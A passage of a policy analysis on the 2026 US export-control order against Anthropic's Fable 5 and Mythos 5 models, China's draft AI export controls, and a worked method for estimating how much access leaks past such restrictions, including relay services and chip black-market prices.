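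Cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), cites encryption as an example of how attempts to limit software exports have generally failed. That is fair for PGP, but he overlooks the years when most foreign browsers used weak keys. A hosted AI model also differs from PGP because the user never receives a file to pass on.

### The order of June 2026

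Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organizations could use it, for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement applied immediately, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

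This was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. It takes effect without the published proposal and public comments that a general rule normally involves. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the June letter as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

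The letter applied to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which does not count American citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign persons. An Indian engineer in Seattle with a green card could therefore use Fable 5, but an Indian colleague in the same office on a work visa could not. Both would have Indian passports and the same IP address, so Anthropic would have needed their immigration papers to tell them apart.

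### Why Anthropic switched the models off for everyone

Anthropic had begun asking some users for identity documents in April, but it had none for most users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" and so suspended both models for all users. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

API customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide to the order, points out that a company may have built a model into internal tools or agents that send requests by themselves. If an American bank's software sent a question to Fable 5 on behalf of a Brazilian employee in Miami, Anthropic would see only the bank's account. The bank would have to identify which of its staff were foreign persons and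 block their requests to the model.

Anthropic had other options, but all of them would have let some barred people through.

| Way of enforcing the order | Barred people who could still get access | Permitted people it would turn away |
|---|---|---|
| Ask users to declare their status | Anyone willing to lie | Almost nobody |
| Block foreign IP addresses | Foreign nationals in the US, and VPN users abroad | Americans abroad |
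| Check documents | People using a borrowed identity, and foreign staff of approved companies | People without the right papers to hand |
| Switch the models off | Nobody | Everyone |

Suppose, for illustration, that Fable 5 had 200 million users, of whom 50 million were in the United States, and that 5% of the US users were neither citizens nor permanent residents. A block on foreign IP addresses would have left those 2.5 million barred users with access. If 5% of the 150 million users abroad had also used a VPN, another 7.5 million barred users would have kept access, ignoring the few Americans among them. Leakage would then have been about 7% of barred users. Switching the models off reduced leakage to zero but also cut off the 47.5 million permitted users in the United States.

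For a streaming service, 7% would be an excellent result. But Anthropic faced possible criminal penalties, and the letter contained no "reasonable precautions" standard that a good geoblock could meet. Any company that received the same letter would probably have done the same, at least for the first few days.

The shutdown is the most extreme form of jurisdiction-based restriction. It prevented almost all leakage but also blocked every permitted user. Some leakage was still possible because anyone with access in the three days before the order could have saved the models' answers, for instance for distillation.

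### From selected partners to everyone

Anthropic and the government negotiated almost daily for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5, without a licence, to listed organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

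A list of approved organizations was much easier to enforce than a rule about nationality, because Anthropic could confirm the identities of 100 institutions and no longer had to know each employee's citizenship. The same approach would not work for a consumer product with millions of users.

On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the order, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for future models. The department can reimpose the restrictions if the company breaks these commitments or circumstances change (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

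Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique that had caused the alarm. The company says the classifier stops that technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The dispute ended with a restriction on what anyone can do with the model instead of on who can use it. Enforcing this restriction doesn't require knowing users' location or nationality, so users can't get around it with a VPN.

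### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He also said the jailbreak could have made a cyberweapon work. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

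A worldwide order makes some sense if the fear is diversion. American officials were reportedly worried that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, including a South Korean telecommunications company. If the order had covered only China and Russia, their intelligence services could have looked for access in a friendly country, much as Russian importers buy European goods through Kazakhstan. But the order also barred people such as a Canadian nurse in Boston, for whom this argument is weaker.

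Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic had billions of dollars at stake, but other laboratories could repeat the test. If the result is right, the order stopped all use of Fable 5 but denied attackers very little of what the Amazon researchers had obtained from it. The same reasoning does not apply to Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

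### Objections to the order

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. People in their field use the models to find flaws before attackers do, so losing access was a practical problem. Rozenshtein raised a similar concern that a ban on foreign nationals could exclude some of the Anthropic researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

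Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called it "cartoonish" for the government to keep America's best models from Britain while it favoured selling advanced chips to China. Several European politicians described America's power to shut off access as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

The order may also have helped Chinese competitors. Shares in Knowledge Atlas, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, rose over 30% on the following Monday, when it also released a new model. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, adds that the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service offering models from many companies, were Chinese that week. But most of that week came before the order, so the ranking shows how strong the alternatives already were, not the order's effect. The share price is somewhat better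 evidence, although the new model could account for part of the rise.

The legal objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A Fable 5 user receives only answers, and the model's weights (its trained parameters) never leave the servers. Congress would also not need the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had power over remote use.

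The government could reply that a rival with enough of the model's answers can copy it through distillation, so access amounts to a slow release of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the deemed-export rule still doesn't cover that version. The comparison is good, though distilling a model may be easier than reconstructing a large program. The government could also argue that some answers are controlled technology, such as instructions for a cyberweapon. This would support blocking those answers, which the safeguards were meant to do, more than it would support blocking the whole model.

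No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. BIS's November rule on remote computing concerns chips and servers, so it doesn't settle the question for models either.

How the government made the decision also drew criticism. Four House members from both parties asked what evidence it had used and whether open-weight models with similar abilities remained unrestricted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law didn't require them to. He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal"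 if they didn't cooperate before releasing a model (S&P Global, 2026). The letter applied for less than three weeks, but it may therefore have a lasting effect. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it limited access to a small group of partners at the government's request, without an order.

### Open-weight models

None of these tools works on an open-weight model once its developer has released it. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because every answer came from servers it controlled or rented. Someone who has downloaded a model can run it offline, and the developer cannot delete the file. The same would be true if someone stole a closed model's weights, so one theft could undo a restriction on hosted access.

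A developer can try to check people before they download a model, but as with PGP, one permitted person can supply everybody else. When Meta offered its first Llama model in February 2023, it gave the files only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, somebody posted them for anyone to download. With Llama 4, Meta relied on the licence's EU exclusion and a form that asks for the user's country. But volunteers routinely republish compressed versions of popular models for home computers, and a European who downloads one may never see Meta's form.

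Nobody seems to have measured how many people in the EU use Llama 4, or Tencent's image generator Hunyuan Image 3.0, despite the licence restrictions. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, publishes download counts but doesn't break them down by country, and a single download can serve one hobbyist or a whole university. Researchers could search published code and scientific papers for Europeans who name these models, as Zhang and colleagues did for relay services. That would miss private use and include some people who are entitled to use the models, such as Europeans working for American companies.

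Without such data, the best guess is that companies obey and individuals mostly don't. A German carmaker has lawyers who read licences, and it could be sued for using a model without permission. A student in Munich with a good graphics card runs almost no risk, because Meta would have to find out and decide it was worth suing. Evasion also takes almost no effort, as it did for Australian teenagers who only had to leave a false age on their accounts. But demand may be low, since Europeans can legally use many other open-weight models.

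High leakage among students may not bother Meta or Tencent, which probably wrote their exclusions to limit their legal exposure in Europe. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 give such exclusions some legal force. If a developer has clearly ruled out the EU market and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, that company takes on the model provider's duties under the EU's AI Act. The licence can therefore protect the developer legally even when it stops few people from using the model.

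A government that wants to deny a capability gets much less from a licence. It would have to act before release and persuade foreign developers to do the same. In 2026 DeepSeek estimated that its best open-weight model was three to six months behind the leading American ones. If that gap holds, an American restriction on a hosted model works for roughly that long before people everywhere can download something similar. However, a model that matches on general tests may still be worse at a specialized skill such as hacking.

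### China's draft controls

China has proposed a different boundary for export controls. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of its list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The draft adds 40 entries, 23 of them in AI, including technologies for large models, agents and computing clusters. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the ministries took comments until 15 November.

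According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), China's outright bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on the country's key sensitive data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or central government work. The commerce ministry says that it wants to prevent misuse, such as AI-written malware that attacks infrastructure, and that it isn't targeting any country.

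The draft covers deploying a model abroad if the model contains restricted technology, but it exempts access through websites, apps and, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), APIs. For example, a company in Hangzhou with a closed model that uses restricted technology could serve customers in Singapore from its data centre in China without a licence, but it would need one to install the same model on a server in Singapore. The American order of June, by contrast, treated a foreigner's question to a server in Virginia as an export.

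China's version doesn't require anyone to work out a user's nationality, which Anthropic failed to do. The government only has to supervise the developers, which are fairly few, well known and based in China. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) notes that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day of the draft, so officials should already be learning who plans to send what abroad.

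Detecting a transfer that a company doesn't register would be harder. The weights of a very large model might take up a terabyte. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can send that abroad in a little over two hours, and encrypted weights look like any other encrypted data. Officials would depend on company records and informers, much as data-protection regulators do. Companies with staff and offices in China have strong reasons to obey, but a single employee with access to the files could still break the rule.

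The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. This is realistic, since China can't recall the DeepSeek models that people around the world have downloaded, but it limits what the controls can achieve because many of China's best models are open-weight. According to the wording Xinhua reports, the exemption covers what has already entered the public domain, so a developer might still need permission before first publishing a model that contains restricted technology. After publication, the government could no longer stop the model from spreading.

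## Estimating the leakage of a given restriction

Analysts can estimate leakage piece by piece, even though they can't measure it directly. The estimate will be rough, but making it shows which assumptions the answer depends on and which data would be most worth collecting.

### A formula and an example

Start with everybody who would use the product if there were no restriction, and divide them into classes that behave differently, such as casual users and professionals. Then estimate four numbers for each class:

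- n, the number of people
- u, how much each of them would use the product without the restriction
- p, the chance that one of them gets through
- q, the share of normal use and quality that somebody gets once through

Leakage = sum of (n × u × p × q) over all classes ÷ sum of (n × u) over all classes

The estimate depends only on each class's share of demand, because doubling everybody's demand doubles both sums. It therefore doesn't require knowing total demand, which is the hardest thing to observe.

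Suppose a million people in a blocked country would send a chatbot 10 million requests a day. Organised buyers are laboratories and large companies that assign staff and money to getting access.

| Class | People | Requests wanted per day | p | q | Requests that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 900,000 | 3 million | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.15 million |
| Professionals | 99,000 | 5 million | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 million |
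| Organised buyers | 1,000 | 2 million | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.71 million |
| Total | 1 million | 10 million | | | 4.26 million |

About 15% of the people get past the restriction, but leakage, measured by use, is about 43%. Casual users make up 60% of the people who get past it but account for less than 4% of the leaked use.

The last column counts a poor answer as less than a full request, because q combines quantity with quality. If the people who got through used the chatbot as much as they wanted but received worse answers, leakage would be 52% by a plain count of requests. Anyone reporting an estimate should say whether it adjusts for answer quality.

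Resellers shouldn't form a class of their own, because their customers already belong to the other classes.

### Which input matters most

The next table halves the chance of getting through for one class at a time.

| Class whose p is halved | People who get through | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 43% |
| Casual users | 10.5% | 42% |
| Professionals | 12.1% | 31% |
| Organised buyers | 15.0% | 34% |

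A provider that made evasion harder for casual users could report that evasion had fallen by almost a third, even though leakage had barely changed. If it instead stopped half of the organised buyers, leakage would fall by nine percentage points, but a survey of the public would show no change.

The professionals' p matters most in this example because they have the largest share of demand. Leakage is 31% if their p is 0.3 and 55% if it is 0.9, so if their p is uncertain, leakage should be reported as a range.

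The formula also assumes, probably wrongly, that the people in a class who get through want the product no more than those who don't. Professionals in the example want about 50 requests a day on average. If the 60% who get through want 75 and the rest want about 14, leakage rises from 43% to 54%. An estimator who suspects such a difference should split the class into heavy and light users.

### Why small obstacles stop most people

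The low p for casual users follows an argument by the political scientist Margaret Roberts. Her *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017) distinguishes censorship through fear of punishment from censorship through friction, where getting information takes extra time or money. China's firewall mostly works through friction. In the surveys she cites, only about 3 to 5% of urban residents used a VPN. Internet users who knew it was possible to get around the firewall but had not done so often said they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too bothersome, and very few said they were afraid.

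Friction affects people unequally. In surveys, those who got round the firewall tended to be younger, richer and better educated, and were more likely to work for a foreign company or to have travelled abroad. These surveys are about a decade old or older, but the pattern supports giving professionals a much higher p than casual users.

This may not carry over to AI, for two reasons. Friction deters people who want something only mildly, but a programmer who uses a model all day wants it a lot. Sellers can also remove the friction. Qian argues that blocking access raises its cost, which creates a profitable market for anyone who can lower it again. A relay service leaves its customers with very little to do. But even if relays tripled the casual users' p to 0.3, leakage in the example would rise by only three percentage points.

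### Bans as a running cost

Account bans are a recurring cost for somebody who evades a restriction every day. If an account costs $20 to set up and lasts two months on average before the provider closes it, bans add $10 a month to the cost of access.

This is a small example of the economics of deterrence. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that people weigh the gain from breaking a rule against the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If a provider closes half of these accounts every month, the average account lasts two months, and $20 spread over two months is again $10 a month.

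Bans therefore deter only people who would gain less than $10 a month, after subtracting the price of each product, from using the blocked product instead of the best alternative. For example, a programmer might pay $20 a month for a blocked model that saves her $100 worth of time, when a free local model would save her $60 worth. The blocked model leaves her $20 a month better off than the local one, so she puts up with the bans. If the local model improves until it saves her $75 worth, the difference falls to $5 and she switches, even though the provider's enforcement hasn't changed.

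As with relay operators, the speed of bans matters most. With the same $20 account, replacing banned accounts costs $20 a month if each lasts a month, and about $87 if each lasts a week. Phone checks add much less. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of fake-account verification prices on more than 500 social media and commercial platforms. According to The Jerusalem Post, services supplying throwaway numbers for phone checks typically charge less than 30 US cents. Spread over two months, a check at that price adds less than 15 cents a month.

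The $10 is too low for a user who also loses prepaid subscription time, saved work or a few days while finding a new account. Losing three days in every 60 would lower q by 5%. The figure is too high for people who share an account through a relay, since ten of them would each pay only $1 a month to replace it.

There is little evidence of what people will pay for uncensored access. In Chen and Yang's experiment with students in Beijing, about 23% of those newly exposed to the uncensored internet later paid to keep their access. Lantern gives the price as $4.50 a month. An extra $10 would have more than tripled that and might have put many of them off. But some may have been willing to pay more than they did, and most had no job that depended on access. Stated interest is a worse guide, since SCCEI reports that 52% of the exposed students were interested in paying, far more than the share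 who paid.

A company with business in the United States risks sanctions as well as a closed account. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* cites industry sources who said that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware directly on their books because they fear US sanctions. The same sources said that strong demand from Chinese technology companies was helping to push up prices. Fear of sanctions seems to have changed how some companies get computing power more than whether they get it.

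### What a black-market price reveals

A black-market price above the normal price suggests scarcity. Smugglers charge for the cost and risk of getting goods past the restriction, and buyers bid against each other for the limited supply.

Chinese prices for servers with Nvidia's B300, a banned Blackwell chip, rose steeply in 2026. In April, Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reported that some had doubled to nearly $1 million after a crackdown on smuggling. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* later put the price at over 8 million yuan, up from around 4 million. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that by late November sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price. This markup is far above those that CNAS reported in 2025.

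Buyers also bid up the prices of less capable chips. In June, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported that servers with five-year-old A100 chips had tripled in price to as much as $82,000, and that buyers were adapting gaming chips for AI work.

A price can rise because enforcement has cut supply, in which case less is getting through, or because demand has grown, in which case more is. The Standard's sources thought both were happening. Comparing prices in two countries helps to separate the two causes, because worldwide demand for AI should raise prices everywhere. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) reports that the rent for B300 chips in China rose nearly 10% after the mid-November US rule on remote computing, while the hourly rent in the United States fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19. The timing suggests that the rule made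 computing power scarcer in China, but a few weeks of data can't show whether that will last.

Asking prices can also mislead. Resellers in Shenzhen said B300 servers had sold out, so hardly anyone may have paid the $3.4 million asking price.

Estimating leakage from a price premium also requires the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers react to price. If the demand curve hasn't shifted and its elasticity is a constant e, buyers who face five times the normal price buy 5^−e times the normal quantity.

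| Elasticity of demand | Share of normal purchases at five times the price |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 9% |

Nobody knows the price elasticity of demand for AI chips in China, so the same premium is compatible with leakage of 9% or 45%. Elasticity is probably low for a laboratory that needs a few hundred chips for an urgent project and higher for a cloud company that has to rent them out at a profit. Russian weapons makers seem to have kept buying components despite high premiums, as buyers with low elasticity do.

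If restricted chips are cheaper in the country they are banned from, the restriction may be adding little cost. In 2024 the Financial Times found that banned Nvidia chips were cheaper to access in China than in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Cheap electricity or idle data centres could also have lowered the price, but such a low price would be hard to reconcile with a severe shortage. Two years later access cost more in China than in the United States, which is fairly good evidence that the restriction had become more expensive to evade.

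The deep discounts that relays offer on Claude need another explanation, because even if evading the restriction cost nothing, the price would fall only to the official one. The relays may be selling stolen access, access shared in breach of contract, or another model sold as Claude. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) tested for fakes at 20 relays that sold access to Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra or both, using questions that the official models usually answered correctly and cheaper models usually got wrong. Accuracy differed from the official model's at seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price, and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time even if price made no difference.

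For Opus 5, the cheap relays averaged 79% correct answers and the other relays 94%, compared with 98% through the official API. This supports a q of roughly 0.8 for the quality of cheap access, though ordinary work might suffer less because the questions were chosen to expose weaker models. The test could also miss substitutions, flagging only 4% of simulations in which GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, replaced a quarter of Astra's answers.

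Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests, and the account balance at one of them confirmed that customers paid for the excess. A half-price relay that bills for three times as many tokens costs more than the official API. Wu and colleagues sent every request from the United States and chose relays that had English websites and accepted cards or PayPal, so the relays most popular in China may be better or worse.

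### Where the numbers can come from

The evidence on websites, sanctions and AI supplies different parts of the formula.

| Input | Streaming and website blocks | Trade sanctions | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand without the restriction (n × u) | Good where records begin before the block | Fair, from pre-war trade | Almost nothing |
| Chance of getting through (p) | Good for some consumers | Hard to separate from quantity | Rough estimate for Chinese scientists in 2023 |
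| Use and quality once through (q) | Some data on time spent | Some data on quantities and substitutes | Quality at some relays, but not quantity |
| Cost of evasion | Little | Price premiums | Prices of accounts, tokens and chips |

Anyone estimating leakage has to check what each figure measures before using it. The 53% of Instagram users in China who kept posting after the block is a share of people, so it can be used as p. Pornhub's 46% is a share of time, so it already reflects p, the quantity part of q, and heavier users being more likely to persist. Using it as p and then multiplying by q would count the same losses twice.

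The largest gap in the data is how demand for AI divides among classes of user. AI companies could help fill it from their own records, which show the split between light and heavy users in the countries they serve. Usage in South Korea or Taiwan would be a reasonable guide to what Chinese users might do without a block, if the company adjusted for income and local competitors. The company could publish each group's share of use without naming any customer. Probably no one has the data to estimate the chance that organised buyers get through, since the most successful ones leave no trace of where they are.

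### Local substitutes

A good local product affects the estimate in two ways. Some people would choose it even if the foreign product were available, so the calculation should exclude them. Others would prefer the foreign product, but not enough to evade a block when they have a local alternative, so their p is lower.

These effects can move leakage in opposite directions. Suppose a local chatbot becomes so good at everyday questions that half of the casual demand in the example would go to it with or without a block. Total demand for the foreign chatbot falls from 10 million to 8.5 million requests, but the number that get through falls only slightly, from 4.26 million to about 4.19 million. Leakage rises from 43% to 49% because the remaining users are more likely, on average, to get through. If the local product instead improves at programming and halves the professionals' p, leakage falls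 to 31%.

China has examples of both strong and weak substitutes. ChinaFile's *IV. Evading the Locknet* suggests that people there use fewer circumvention tools than they once did, probably because of a government crackdown and because domestic apps have replaced foreign ones. For programming, the replacement is less complete. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reports that engineers and academics at several Chinese institutions said they preferred Claude to Chinese models.

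Restrictions can also speed up the arrival of substitutes. 方 cites a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets towards Chinese chips. If those chips are good enough, demand for smuggled foreign chips will fall and the controls will appear to leak less, even though they deny China less computing power than before.

### When one leak is enough

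Sceptics of restrictions often argue that a single success defeats them, which is true for anything that can be copied and kept. If each attempt to steal a model's weights has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one copy, and 500 have a 99% chance. A defence that stops 99% of attempts would therefore be poor protection for weights, although it would be excellent for a streaming service. For weights, the chance of at least one success is more useful than the leakage rate. It equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is each attempt's chance of success and k is the number of attempts.

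The same reasoning applies to a single dangerous answer, such as the missing step in making a weapon. Getting one answer adds almost nothing to total use, so a leakage rate of 0.001% could include the only case that matters. But few dangerous projects depend on one answer. A person who needs months of help with failed experiments has to keep getting access, and each new account gives the provider another chance to notice them.

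A company that needs sustained access to a model, such as one whose programmers use it all day, gains little from one successful login if the provider closes the account that afternoon. It keeps its access only as long as it keeps paying for replacement accounts.

Distillation falls in between. A laboratory needs many answers before it can train on them, but afterwards it keeps the benefit even if it permanently loses access. If each of the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic linked to distillation in February 2026 had cost $20 to set up, the total would have been $480,000, or three cents for each of the 16 million exchanges. Closing the accounts ten times as fast would have raised the total to $4.8 million, or 30 cents an exchange. That might deter a small company, but a well-funded laboratory could consider it cheap training data.

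Whoever steals a model's weights still needs chips to run them. A small number of servers can run a leading model for a few people, but serving millions of users takes many thousands of chips. The stolen copy also falls behind as the developer releases better models. After a theft, restricting access to that model no longer works, but restricting chips can still limit how many people use the copy.
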